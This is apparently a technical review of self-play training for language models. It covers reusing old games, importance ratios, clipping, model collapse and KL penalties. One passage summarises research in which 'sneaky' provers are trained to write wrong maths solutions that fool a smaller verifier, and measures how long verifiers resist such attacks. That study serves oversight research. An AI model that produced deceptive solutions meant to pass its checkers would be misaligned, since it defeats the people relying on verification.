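Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Suppose the opponent played rock in one round and paper in the next. The best response to the latest round is scissors. But against an even mix of rock and paper, scissors wins half its games and loses half, while paper wins half and draws the rest, so a player using fictitious play chooses paper. Players using this method still cycle through the moves, but they switch less and less often, and their average play approaches an equal mix of the three, which no opponent can exploit.

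In SPIN, fictitious play means drawing the losing responses in equal shares from every earlier checkpoint in the self-play run. Alami and colleagues found that combining it with their KL penalty brought slight gains in writing, humanities and STEM, and a slight loss in reasoning. Without the penalty, the gains in writing, roleplay and STEM looked larger. These results also come from radar charts. They recommend fictitious play as an option from the third round, because there are few earlier checkpoints to average before then. They also cite theoretical work in which a smoothed form of fictitious play is equivalent to a learning rule with a regulariser, so averaging opponents may steady training somewhat as a penalty does.

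Equal shares become less attractive as rounds accumulate. In round ten, only a tenth of the data would involve the newest opponent, and the model may have nothing left to learn from the round-one opponent. AlphaStar addressed this by choosing past opponents based partly on how hard they were to beat.

Averaging over old *opponents*, as fictitious play does, differs slightly from keeping old *games*. The two are equivalent in SPIN because the dataset supplies the winning side and only the opponent's responses change. A stored SPC game, however, also contains the critic's own old response. AlphaStar avoided this problem by playing new games against old opponents, which took more computation.

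### Accumulating or replacing data

Related research on *model collapse* studies what happens when generative models train on the output of earlier models, generation after generation. In early experiments, quality steadily declined. These experiments mostly replaced the old data with each generation, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether keeping the old data would help.

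Researchers trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They then had each trained model write a new dataset of the same size, and trained a fresh model either on that dataset alone or on all the data so far, including the original stories. In a third setup, they replaced the old data but had the latest model write enough text to match the size of the accumulated set.

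They also analyzed a linear regression model, in which they could calculate the error exactly. If the first model's error is 1, replacing the data each generation gives an error of n after n generations. Accumulating the data gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because generation i's data makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, so its noise contributes 1/i² to the squared error. If the data is replaced but each training set is as large as the accumulated one would be, the error is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit.

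| Strategy | Test loss of a 9-million-parameter GPT-2, generation 4 (generation 1: 1.82) | Error in the linear model, generation 10 (generation 1: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 2.39 | 10 |
| Replace, matched size | 2.18 | 2.93 |
| Accumulate | 1.74 | 1.55 |

Lower is better in both columns. Matching the size closed about a third of the gap between replacing and accumulating in the language model, so most of the benefit came from the older data. Three larger models, with up to 126 million parameters, showed the same pattern. In an experiment with face images, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

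This supports keeping old data, but it only partly transfers to self-play. The models of Gerstgrasser and colleagues had no rewards or opponents, and their aim was to reproduce the original stories. In self-play, a program scores every game, which adds information the model didn't have, and the purpose is to move the model some way from its starting point. SPAG replaced its games each round and still improved for three rounds. In the Gerstgrasser experiment, the accumulated set also always contained the original human-chosen data, so the results don't show that old *generated* data is valuable without it. The closest equivalent to that original data in self-play is the set of trusted examples in the SFT loss, so a group that keeps every old game but drops those examples has not copied the strategy that worked.

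A more recent review by Xie and Hu (2026), *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, gives similar advice. They recommend keeping a core of human data in every round, adding generated data to the existing data instead of replacing it, and limiting the generated share. They say the safe limit depends on the task. If diversity or performance on rare cases declines, they advise lowering the generated share and returning to the last stable checkpoint.

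They also recommend recording how each piece of data was generated, including the sampling temperature and the model's lineage. This is especially useful for merged games, because calculating a response's probability ratio requires knowing which checkpoint wrote it, as does removing one bad round without discarding the others.

### Keeping the data but not the weights

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI took merging further in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), which aimed to train models to write solutions that people can check. In their game, a *prover* writes solutions to grade-school maths problems and a smaller *verifier* scores them. The researchers prompt the prover to be either helpful, by writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or sneaky, by writing wrong ones that the verifier accepts.

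Each round has two stages. The verifier first learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Every earlier round contributes an equal share, and the total number of solutions per problem stays the same. The prover then trains with online reinforcement learning against the finished verifier, with a small KL penalty towards its starting point. At the end of the round, both models go back to their original weights, and only the verifier's data mixture carries over.

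Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack the verifiers and found that verifiers from later rounds took longer to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fifth round. The helpful prover also became more accurate over the rounds, and time-limited human judges became better at checking its solutions.

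The size of the opponent mattered a great deal. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive text. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause. The imbalance in SPC was of a different kind, because the two players were the same size and one had learned faster.

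The mixing ratio was the main setting the group tuned. They chose it at one verifier size, based on whether robustness rose over the rounds, and then used the same ratio at the other sizes. Selection therefore explains part of the rise at that size, but not the rise at the others. They don't report how much worse the rejected ratios were.

They also balanced the solutions from each earlier prover so that half were correct. If only the whole set were balanced, most solutions from round one might be correct and most from round three wrong, and a verifier could score well by recognising each round's style without checking any maths. A similar shortcut did appear between roles. In the first round, a very small model could learn to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly, and under one version of the reward this remained true in every later round. With that reward, the verifiers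 didn't become consistently more robust from round to round.

Old data is unusually safe to reuse in this game because the verifier learns by supervised training on labels of whether a solution is correct, and those labels don't change as the verifier or prover improves. The prover's reward does depend on its current opponent, and the prover never trains on old games.

### Choosing the games, the opponent and the starting point

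The prover-verifier game suggests keeping a game only if it would still get the same score with the current models. In SPC, a critique that correctly identifies an error remains correct however either model changes. But a planted error that fooled Critic-0 may not fool its successor. If it doesn't, keeping it as a win teaches the generator to exploit a weakness that no longer exists. Taboo games have this problem for both players, since each player's result depends on the other's mistakes.

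A developer can also keep only part of a game. In SPC, most of the compute for a planted error goes to the repeated solver runs that show it does damage, and those results remain valid. So a developer could keep the planted errors, discard the old critiques, and have the checkpoint that is about to train write new ones. This would refresh the generator's rewards if that checkpoint is also the intended opponent, and it would remove the mismatch in the critic's data. None of these groups tested this option, but it requires only a few short critiques per error.

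A developer can choose an opponent by measuring win rates on a few hundred games before generating a full round. The SPC results suggest caution when one side wins nearly all the time, but they don't establish a threshold. If the newest opponent is too weak or too strong, an older checkpoint may give a closer game. Including some past opponents also guards against cycling, and α-SPIN's two-round history is an easy place to start.

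The starting checkpoint determines how many times the final model has trained on each game. Suppose a developer keeps all games for five rounds and makes one pass over the merged set each round. If each round continues from the latest checkpoint, the final model has trained on the round-one games five times and the newest games once. If each round restarts from the original checkpoint, it has trained on every game once. Restarting also prevents drift from building up across rounds, but each round takes longer as the merged set grows, and the model keeps only what it can relearn from the merged data. SPIN avoids most of the repetition by dropping games after two rounds.

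SPC's successful arrangement combined a restart with an unusual choice of player, and would be hard to continue for many rounds. If Critic-0 writes every critique, the critic's data always matches the model that trains on it, but the generator never plays against a stronger critic. The generator may eventually learn to beat Critic-0 almost every time, which would make the game lopsided in the generator's favor. Chen and colleagues stopped after two rounds, when the generator was still winning less than a third of its games. A longer run would have to bring in newer critics and train on their critiques.

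## Updating a model on old games: probability ratios and losing examples

Merged games contain responses that the current model might no longer give. Probability ratios correct for this, and the correction is exact on average for one player facing an unchanged opponent. But the ratios vary so widely over a long response that most developers cap them, split them by token or leave them out, a choice that matters most for losing responses.

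### The gradient for stored responses

Suppose a model gives response y to a prompt x with probability π_θ(y | x), and the response earns R(y). The average reward is the sum of π_θ(y | x) · R(y) over all responses. Training follows the gradient of this sum, the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This gives the ordinary policy gradient:

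∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x)

Each term contains the factor π_θ, so the sum is an average over the current model's own responses, and fresh responses estimate it directly. Stored responses came from a behaviour policy μ. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ leaves the sum unchanged:

∇J = Σ_y μ(y | x) · [π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x)] · R(y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x)

This is now an average over μ's responses, each weighted by its probability ratio. If the current model is three times as likely as the old checkpoint to give a response, each stored copy of that response counts three times. The advantage can replace the reward, because subtracting the same baseline from every reward doesn't change the average gradient.

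The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, only if several conditions hold. The old checkpoint must have been able to produce every response the current model might give. The ratio must cover the whole response and use the checkpoint's actual sampling probability. The reward must still be correct, and the stored responses must be a fair sample of what the checkpoint produced. Self-play systems often break this last condition on purpose. SPAG keeps only winning moves and SPC selects examples in fixed proportions, and the probability ratio doesn't correct for either selection.

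Even an unbiased estimate can be very noisy. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If training raises every token's probability by 2% in one 200-token response and lowers every token's probability by 2% in another, the ratios are 1.02^200 (about 52) and 0.98^200 (about 0.018). The first response counts almost 3,000 times as much as the second.

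Ratios average 1 over many responses from the old checkpoint, so a few very large ones balance many small ones. Suppose one response in a batch of 100 has a ratio of 52 and the other 99 have a ratio of 0.5. That response carries more than half the total weight. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw² for weights w, is a common measure of this problem. Here it is about 3.8, so the batch is worth roughly four equally weighted responses.

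### Recording the right probabilities

In merged data, each response needs the probability that its own checkpoint gave it. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and refreshed the copy that generated responses only every 96 updates. In one set of runs, the software instead recomputed the "old" probabilities with the model in training at the start of each update, so every ratio was exactly 1 and clipping never took effect. Accuracy peaked at 73% to 74%, then fell below 30% in all three runs.

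When Pan used the probabilities recorded at generation and capped the ratio at 2, accuracy ended between 76% and 79%. This doesn't show that ordinary clipping with the right probabilities would have worked as well, since the successful runs used the capped ratio. The mistake is also easy to miss, because with a refresh every 64 updates the faulty runs still ended at 74% to 78%.

A developer who merges rounds could make the same mistake by recomputing all the old probabilities with the checkpoint that training starts from. Games from rounds one and three would then both begin with a ratio of 1, no matter how much the model had changed between those rounds.

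### The opponent has changed too

The probability of a whole game depends on both players' moves, so the full correction is the learner's ratio multiplied by the opponent's. Cheng and colleagues derived SPAG's loss with the opponent fixed at the copy that played the round, which makes the opponent's ratio 1. This assumption is reasonable within a round, but not for the older games in a merged set.

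Suppose a planted error fools Critic-0 60% of the time but Critic-1 only 20% of the time. With rewards of +1 and −1, the generator's average reward for that error falls from +0.2 to −0.6. The generator may be just as likely to plant the error as before. If so, its probability ratio is 1, and training on the old games still reinforces an error that now usually loses.

Weighting each stored game by the critic's probability ratio fixes this. Each stored miss counts 0.20/0.60, or one third, and each stored catch counts 0.80/0.40, or two. The weighted average is 0.6 × ⅓ × 1 + 0.4 × 2 × (−1) = −0.6, the correct value against Critic-1. But a real critique is a long text, so its ratio would be as noisy as the learner's, and multiplying the two ratios makes the noise worse.

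*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied a multi-agent correction of this kind to small StarCraft battles, gradually reducing the weight of obsolete data. It also tested a "fingerprint", an extra input to each agent's value estimate that indicated the data's age. Both methods let several agents learn successfully from stored experience, but the agents were not language models.

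The opponent correction is necessary only if the aim is to beat the current opponent. If the aim is to do well against the average of past opponents, as in fictitious play, the old results are still valid.

### Capping, splitting or dropping the ratio

PPO limits the effect of large ratios by *clipping*. For a ratio ρ and advantage A, it maximises the smaller of ρ · A and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A, where clip raises ratios below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers ratios above 1.2 to 1.2. A winning response stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a losing one stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. This prevents an example from repeatedly pushing the model further, but the model also stops learning from it.

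The probability ratio for a whole response reaches the clipping limit after very small increases in its token probabilities. If each of 200 token probabilities rises by 0.1%, the ratio rises to 1.22. Most implementations therefore calculate and clip a separate ratio for each token.

Clipping each token still discards useful information when data is old. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found that clipping mostly removed tokens where the model was unsure how to continue, such as "First", "simplify" and "Thus". On a 32-billion-parameter model, clipping affected 0.05% of tokens with nearly fresh data and 1.22% with data at least 256 updates old. The share is small, but these tokens often determine how the rest of the solution proceeds.

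Per-token ratios also don't account for how likely the model is to reach a token. An exact correction would multiply each token's ratio by the ratios of all the tokens before it. Suppose the 20th token has a ratio of 0.0001 and the later ones have ratios near 1. The current model would almost never write that opening, yet the later tokens still receive nearly full weight. SPAG has the same problem between utterances. Its estimate, which Cheng and colleagues call unbiased, is unbiased only while the player's earlier utterances are as probable as they were when it played the game.

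In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) traced a training collapse to this omission. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. They made 1,024 updates on each stored dataset and let ratios rise to 5 before clipping. The ratios of losing tokens fell sharply before the collapse.

They then tried removing different parts of the losing responses from training. Removing only the tokens with ratios below 0.0001 didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens that followed them did. The damage came from training on text that followed openings the model had almost stopped producing. So they skipped a losing response entirely once any of its tokens had a ratio below the threshold.

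Some methods leave out the ratio. For winning responses, the update is then ordinary imitation, which is stable and needs no stored probabilities. It also helps the model learn good responses that currently have low probability under the model, whereas a small ratio would remove nearly all of their effect on the update. However, imitation pulls the model towards the old checkpoint's successful behaviour, even when better responses exist.

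| Weight | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response ratio | Unbiased if the conditions hold | A few responses can dominate |
| Whole-response ratio, capped at 1 | Much less noise | Biased, and slow to learn good but unlikely responses |
| Per-token ratio with clipping | Keeps individual updates small | Ignores earlier tokens and stops learning from clipped ones |
| No ratio | Little noise and no stored probabilities | Unlimited push against losing responses |

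### Why losing examples can damage a model

Imagine a model with two possible responses, one of which loses. The old checkpoint gave the losing response a probability of 50%. The table shows how strongly the update lowers that response's raw score, which the model converts into a probability:

| Current probability of losing response | Push from plain log-likelihood | Push with ratio weighting |
|---|---|---|
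| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

When training lowers the probability of a losing response, ratio weighting makes the updates weaker as the response becomes less likely. Plain log-likelihood makes them stronger, and the loss can keep falling without limit. Lowering the probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces the loss as much as lowering it from 100% to 1%. Fresh data avoids this problem because a model rarely generates a response that it has made very unlikely, but a stored response stays in the dataset.

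Lowering one token's probability raises the total probability of the others. Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens 50%, 40% and 10%, and the first belongs to a losing response. One fairly large update on the raw scores, with a step size of 1, changes the probabilities to 30%, 59% and 11%. Nearly all of the removed probability goes to the second token, which was already the most likely alternative. If that token is also a mistake, the update has reinforced it. In a real network, responses also share weights, so making one response less likely can change the probabilities of many others, including good ones.

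In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They generated 16 solutions for each GSM8K training problem, scored them +1 or −1, and made one pass over the data without a KL penalty. Training without ratios raised accuracy at first, but the model then collapsed and produced mostly degenerate text. PPO stayed stable but soon stopped improving because most of the data fell outside its clipping range.

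Training with the team's own method, TOPR, kept improving the model. TOPR uses no ratio for winning responses and caps the ratio at 1 for losing ones, which can otherwise have ratios far above 1. In a harder test, 60% of the examples were losing ones and the team greatly loosened a separate limit on the size of each update. Training with uncapped ratios raised the share of bad solutions from the base model's 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the base model.

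*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that losing examples, meaning responses with negative advantages, contributed most of the gradient when training used old data. The model's outputs also became much less varied, leaving it fewer alternatives to learn from.

### What this means for SPAG and SPC

Cheng and colleagues give no experiment to support their decision to drop SPAG's losing moves. An unlimited push against these moves can't fully explain the instability they reported, because SPAG's loss includes a probability ratio. The ratio could still cause instability because it has no cap, so a losing utterance that becomes more probable gets a stronger push. Instability could also arise because the loss ignores whether the model would still reach the point in the conversation where the utterance occurred.

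SPC's critic improved while training on equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts. Its losing examples may be safer than those in Taboo because a step can only be judged correct or incorrect, so probability removed from the wrong verdict mostly moves to the right one. Probability removed from a bad Taboo clue can move to countless alternatives, many of them no better. This explanation is a guess, and the two systems differ in many other ways. The pairing that Chen and colleagues used also gives the critic a good alternative for the same step, although some pairwise losses can lower the probability of the good response too.

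Giving losing responses more weight than winning ones may work better than an even split. Le Roux and colleagues built datasets of 50,000 responses and varied the baseline so that winning responses had from 1% to 100% of the total weight. Accuracy was highest when winners had about 10% to 20%, and it fell markedly above 50%. Training on winners alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR on the full data.

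Subtracting the average reward always gives winners and losers equal total weight when rewards are +1 and −1. Winners therefore have 50% of the weight in SPC, and they have 100% in SPAG. Both shares are well above the best range in the maths experiments. Giving losing examples more weight is worth testing in self-play, but only with a capped probability ratio, and the best balance for a game could be quite different from the best balance for maths.

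### How old the data can be

Researchers have extensively tested training on old data with maths problems, where a correct answer remains correct however much the model changes. Zheng and colleagues delayed each batch by a set number of updates and used it only once. With a delay of 256 updates, standard GRPO lost accuracy on all six models. Removing clipping restored much of the early progress, sometimes to the level reached with fresh data, but training eventually collapsed.

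Their alternative, M2PO, removes the tokens with the most extreme ratios until the average squared log ratio of the remaining tokens it can restrict falls below 0.04. Tian and colleagues instead had the model generate a large dataset, train on it for 1,024 updates, and repeat this four times. Their design is closer to self-play in rounds, although it discards each dataset before generating the next. The table compares average accuracy on each team's maths benchmarks:

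| Test | Nearly fresh data, GRPO | Old data, GRPO | Old data, modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |
| Tian and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Tian and colleagues, Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |

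Both teams reported the checkpoint with the best average score, so these numbers may not show a later decline. In *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026), M2PO's accuracy peaked and then fell with data only 32 updates old. Zheng and colleagues found that TOPR and several other methods broke down early at a delay of 256. No method is reliably safe with old data across different setups.

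The update rule made a large difference in other tests too. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that GRPO and two related methods all lost accuracy when the number of updates per batch of responses rose from 4 to 16. *VESPO* (2026) tested up to 64 updates with a 30-billion-parameter model. Its method reached 61.8% and GRPO 48.6%, while another method collapsed.

Refreshing the data occasionally seems to help. When Tian and colleagues kept the total number of updates at 4,096, accuracy was 45.7% with one dataset, 46.1% with two, 48.0% with four and 47.3% with eight. These differences are small, but they suggest a few rounds can provide most of the benefit of newer data.

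Stability depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, refreshed the generating model every 8, 16 or 32 updates and tried four learning rates on two small Llama models. Runs stayed stable when the refresh interval times the learning rate was at most 0.0000016, and collapsed when it was 0.0000032 or more. Doubling the interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate to keep training stable.

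Among the unstable runs, lowering the learning rate only delayed the collapse, from 32 updates at a rate of 0.000001 to 320 at 0.0000001. A short run can therefore look stable because it ends before the collapse. With a refresh every 32 updates, however, the larger model stayed stable for about 1,400 updates at rates of 0.00000008 or lower.

These exact limits don't carry over to self-play. SPAG used a learning rate of 0.000002 and batches of 128. If each of its 50,000 games counted as one example, a round would take about 390 updates, and the product would be about 500 times the largest stable value in the main Llama tests. SPAG didn't collapse, perhaps because it trained only on winners and used both safeguards. Longer rounds therefore need a lower learning rate, followed by a test run of the full intended length.

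Merged training also repeats examples, which can do harm however old they are. In another of Pan's experiments, a software error caused the model to train on the same 48 responses for the first 33 updates. All four runs with capped ratios later fell to zero reward. Two runs with the same schedule of data ages but a new batch for every update kept learning and reached 67% to 68% on held-out problems. This is a reason to be careful about training on old games again each round.

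Experiments that mix old and new responses come closest to merged training. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) kept fresh responses in every batch, added old ones with large advantages and discarded any that were too old. This method beat both GRPO and simpler reuse of old responses on three model sizes. *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* also combines current and past data.

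None of these language-model experiments on data age used self-play. SPAG and SPC used self-play but didn't test how the age of the games affected results. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used self-play and tested data age, and it found that older data considerably slowed learning, but its agents played a video game and were not language models. It is therefore still unknown how old merged language-model games can be before they harm training.

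### A procedure for using old games

1. **Save the probabilities at generation.** Store the log probability of every token, along with the sampling settings. The generating software already computes these numbers, so saving them costs little. Store the opponent's as well if the update might correct for its changes.
2. **Tag every example.** Record its round and the checkpoints that played both roles.
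3. **Check the ratios before the first update.** Responses from the starting checkpoint should have ratios very close to 1, with small differences because generation and training software calculate probabilities slightly differently. If responses from every older checkpoint also have ratios of exactly 1, the software is probably using the wrong probabilities.
4. **Track the spread separately for each round.** Plot the average squared log ratio per token, the effective sample size for whole responses, and the share of losing responses with a token ratio below 0.0001. Token averages alone can mislead. A 2% rise in every token gives an average squared log ratio of only 0.0004, a hundredth of M2PO's limit, yet the ratio for a 200-token response is 52.
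5. **Act on the round that is causing trouble.** If its ratios keep spreading, stop the update and try again from the last good checkpoint with a lower learning rate or without that round's losing examples. If that doesn't help, replace the round's games with new ones.

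## The KL penalty: reference model, direction and estimator

Capping probability ratios limits how much a model learns from any one stored response, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. Developers use the KL penalty to limit the total change. Its weight, β, only partly determines how well it works. Two runs with the same β can produce very different models if they use different reference models, and some common ways of coding the penalty have no effect or push the model away from its reference.

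### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, without the SFT term, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Since R(y) equals β · ln exp(R(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) generally doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

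π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

The best policy is the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the policy. Alami and colleagues also start from this formula, because SPIN's loss comes from solving it for the reward.

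### Fixed and previous-round references

Suppose two responses start at 50% each and earn rewards of 1 and 0, with β = 1. In the first round, the best policy gives the better response odds of 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If the reference is fixed, every later round has the same solution, so the model stays at 73%. If the reference is instead the previous round's model, the odds rise by another factor of 2.7 in the second round.

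| Round | Fixed reference: better response | KL from start | Previous-round reference: better response | KL from previous round | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.11 | 88% | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.11 | 95% | 0.03 | 0.50 |

A previous-round reference limits how far the model moves in each round, while a fixed reference limits how far it moves in total. After n rounds with a previous-round reference, the model is proportional to π_0 · exp(nR/β), where π_0 is the model before self-play. Three rounds at β = 1 therefore produce the same model as one round against a fixed reference at β = 1/3.

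A training log that records only the KL from the previous round can miss this drift. In the example, that KL shrinks every round and totals only 0.21 nats, yet the final model's KL from the original checkpoint is 0.50 nats. KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the total can exceed the sum of the rounds. A group using a previous-round reference therefore also needs to measure KL from the original checkpoint.

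These numbers hold only if training finds the exact optimum in every round and the reward gap stays at 1. Real self-play meets neither condition. One pass over a few thousand games usually stops short of the optimum, so the result also depends on the starting checkpoint. The opponent also adapts, which changes the gap. If it learned to counter the better response, so that the gap fell to 0.5 in round two and zero in round three, a model with a previous-round reference would stop at 82%, while one with a fixed reference would drop back to 62% and then to 50%. They differ because the fixed-reference solution depends only on the rewards in the current training set, while the previous-round solution depends on the sum of the rewards from every round.

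That sum causes a problem with merged data. If each round trains on an equal mix of all the games so far, a model with a fixed reference responds to the average reward across rounds, much as in fictitious play. With a previous-round reference, the same mix gives the first round's rewards a weight of 1 in round one, 1/2 in round two and 1/3 in round three, for a total of 1.83. The second round's rewards get 0.83 and the newest get 0.33, so the oldest games have 5.5 times the influence of the newest. No experiment has tested this prediction, but it is a reason to pair merged data with a fixed reference, as SPC does, and to keep a previous-round reference for fresh games, as SPAG does.

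A fixed reference still guarantees little if β is small. The best policy's reward minus its KL penalty must be at least the reference's reward, since the reference has no penalty. β times the KL therefore can't exceed the reward gained. With rewards between −1 and 1, the gain is at most 2, so the KL is at most 2/β. SPC uses a β of 0.1, which limits the KL to 20 nats per response, and the best policy would multiply the odds of a winning response against a losing one by about 485 million. The limit is looser if the code averages KL over tokens instead of summing it.

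### Penalising distance from two references

A developer who wants to limit both the step and the total can penalise distance from the previous checkpoint, p, with weight w and from the base model, q, with weight 1 − w. This is the penalty in α-SPIN. It is equivalent to a single penalty towards the *geometric mixture* of the two models:

m(y) = p(y)^w · q(y)^(1−w) / C

where C is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any response,

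w · ln[π(y)/p(y)] + (1 − w) · ln[π(y)/q(y)] = ln π(y) − ln[p(y)^w · q(y)^(1−w)] = ln[π(y)/m(y)] − ln C

Averaging both sides over the current model's responses gives

w · KL(π ‖ p) + (1 − w) · KL(π ‖ q) = KL(π ‖ m) − ln C

Since C doesn't depend on π, it has no effect on training. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves the same identity for any number of references.

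If the previous checkpoint gives the better of two responses a 95% probability and the base model gives it 50%, an equal geometric mixture gives it 81%. An ordinary average would give it 73%.

The identity also shows how weak the pull towards the base model can be. With Alami and colleagues' w of 0.95, the toy model reaches 94.5% after three rounds, compared with 95.3% with no pull. Over many rounds, it settles where a fixed reference with weight β(1 − w), here β/20, would have put it. Any w below 1 therefore eventually limits the total distance from the base model, but a three-round run may end long before that limit matters.

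A geometric mixture is easy to train against because its log probability is a weighted average of the two models' log probabilities, plus a constant C that drops out. Sampling from the mixture is hard, however, because a language model generates one token at a time, while C normalizes probabilities over whole responses.

For example, suppose a response has two tokens and the first is A or B, at 50% each in both models. After A, the models agree on the second token's probabilities. After B, one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other reverses them. An equal geometric mixture of whole responses puts 62.5% on responses that begin with A, while mixing the models token by token puts only 50% on them. To sample from the whole-response mixture, a program would have to account for the disagreement after B before choosing the first token.

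Alami and colleagues wanted such samples because SPIN's loss assumes that the responses come from the reference model. They fine-tuned the model as a GFlowNet, a type of network trained to sample in proportion to a given score, but performance fell from the second round onwards. They suggested using an ordinary average instead, since sampling from it only requires picking one of the two models at random for each response.

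### Reverse KL, forward KL and chi-squared divergence

KL depends on the order of the two distributions. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called *reverse KL* and averages over the current model's responses. *Forward KL*, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem by two methods, each half the time, and training moves the current model to 99% and 1%. The reverse KL is 0.64 nats and the forward KL is 1.61. If the model drops the second method, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, but forward KL becomes infinite. A forward KL penalty therefore does more to stop the model from dropping methods the reference uses. Reverse KL is larger in the opposite case, when the model adopts a method the reference rarely uses.

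The best policy changes too. With forward KL it is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula raises the odds of good responses less sharply than an exponential does.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proposed a penalty based on *chi-squared divergence*:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · Σ_y π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]²

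The table shows where exact optimisation would take a response that earns 1 more than the alternative:

| Reference probability | β | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.995% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 96% | 90% | 1.1% |

Chi-squared is the stronger penalty only for responses that the reference rarely gives. If R is the range of the rewards, chi-squared limits a response's probability to roughly 1 + R/β times its reference value, while reverse KL allows exp(R/β) times. In the last row, those limits are 11 and about 22,000. For common responses, chi-squared can be the weakest of the three penalties, and it lets the losing response's probability fall to exactly zero. Huang and colleagues added a KL term to it, partly to prevent this.

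Huang and colleagues restrict rare responses because offline data provides little evidence about them. If a planted error appears once in the stored games and the critic misses it by chance, the error has a high estimated reward and a low reference probability. Reverse KL allows a model to put nearly all its probability on that error. They proved that their method performs nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, and it requires only a one-line change to DPO's loss.

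The proof assumes that the reference model generated the data, which is only partly true of merged rounds. It also assumes that a single reward explains all the preferences. Huang and colleagues showed that the same guarantee is impossible when preferences can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. A self-play version of their method has a weaker guarantee that requires broader data.

Restricting rare responses also slows the spread of real discoveries. With a fixed reference, the response in the last row would stay at 1.1%. If the reference were instead the previous round's model, the response would reach 12% after two rounds and 100% after three, so new games could test it before each increase.

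### Estimating KL from samples

No program can add up the KL over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the responses it has. Most code uses one of these formulas, which the researcher John Schulman described in a blog post:

- K1 = ln(π/π_ref)
- K2 = ½ · [ln(π/π_ref)]²
- K3 = π_ref/π − 1 − ln(π_ref/π)

In the example with 73% and 27%, K1 is 0.38 for the first response and −0.62 for the second, while K3 is 0.06 and 0.24 respectively. Weighted by the model's probabilities, both average 0.11, the correct KL, but K3 is never negative and varies less. K2 averages 0.10, which is slightly too low.

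An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the weights affects KL by changing both which responses the model gives and the log ratio of each response. If the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, it treats the estimate as a constant, so the update captures only the first effect. Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it captures only the second.

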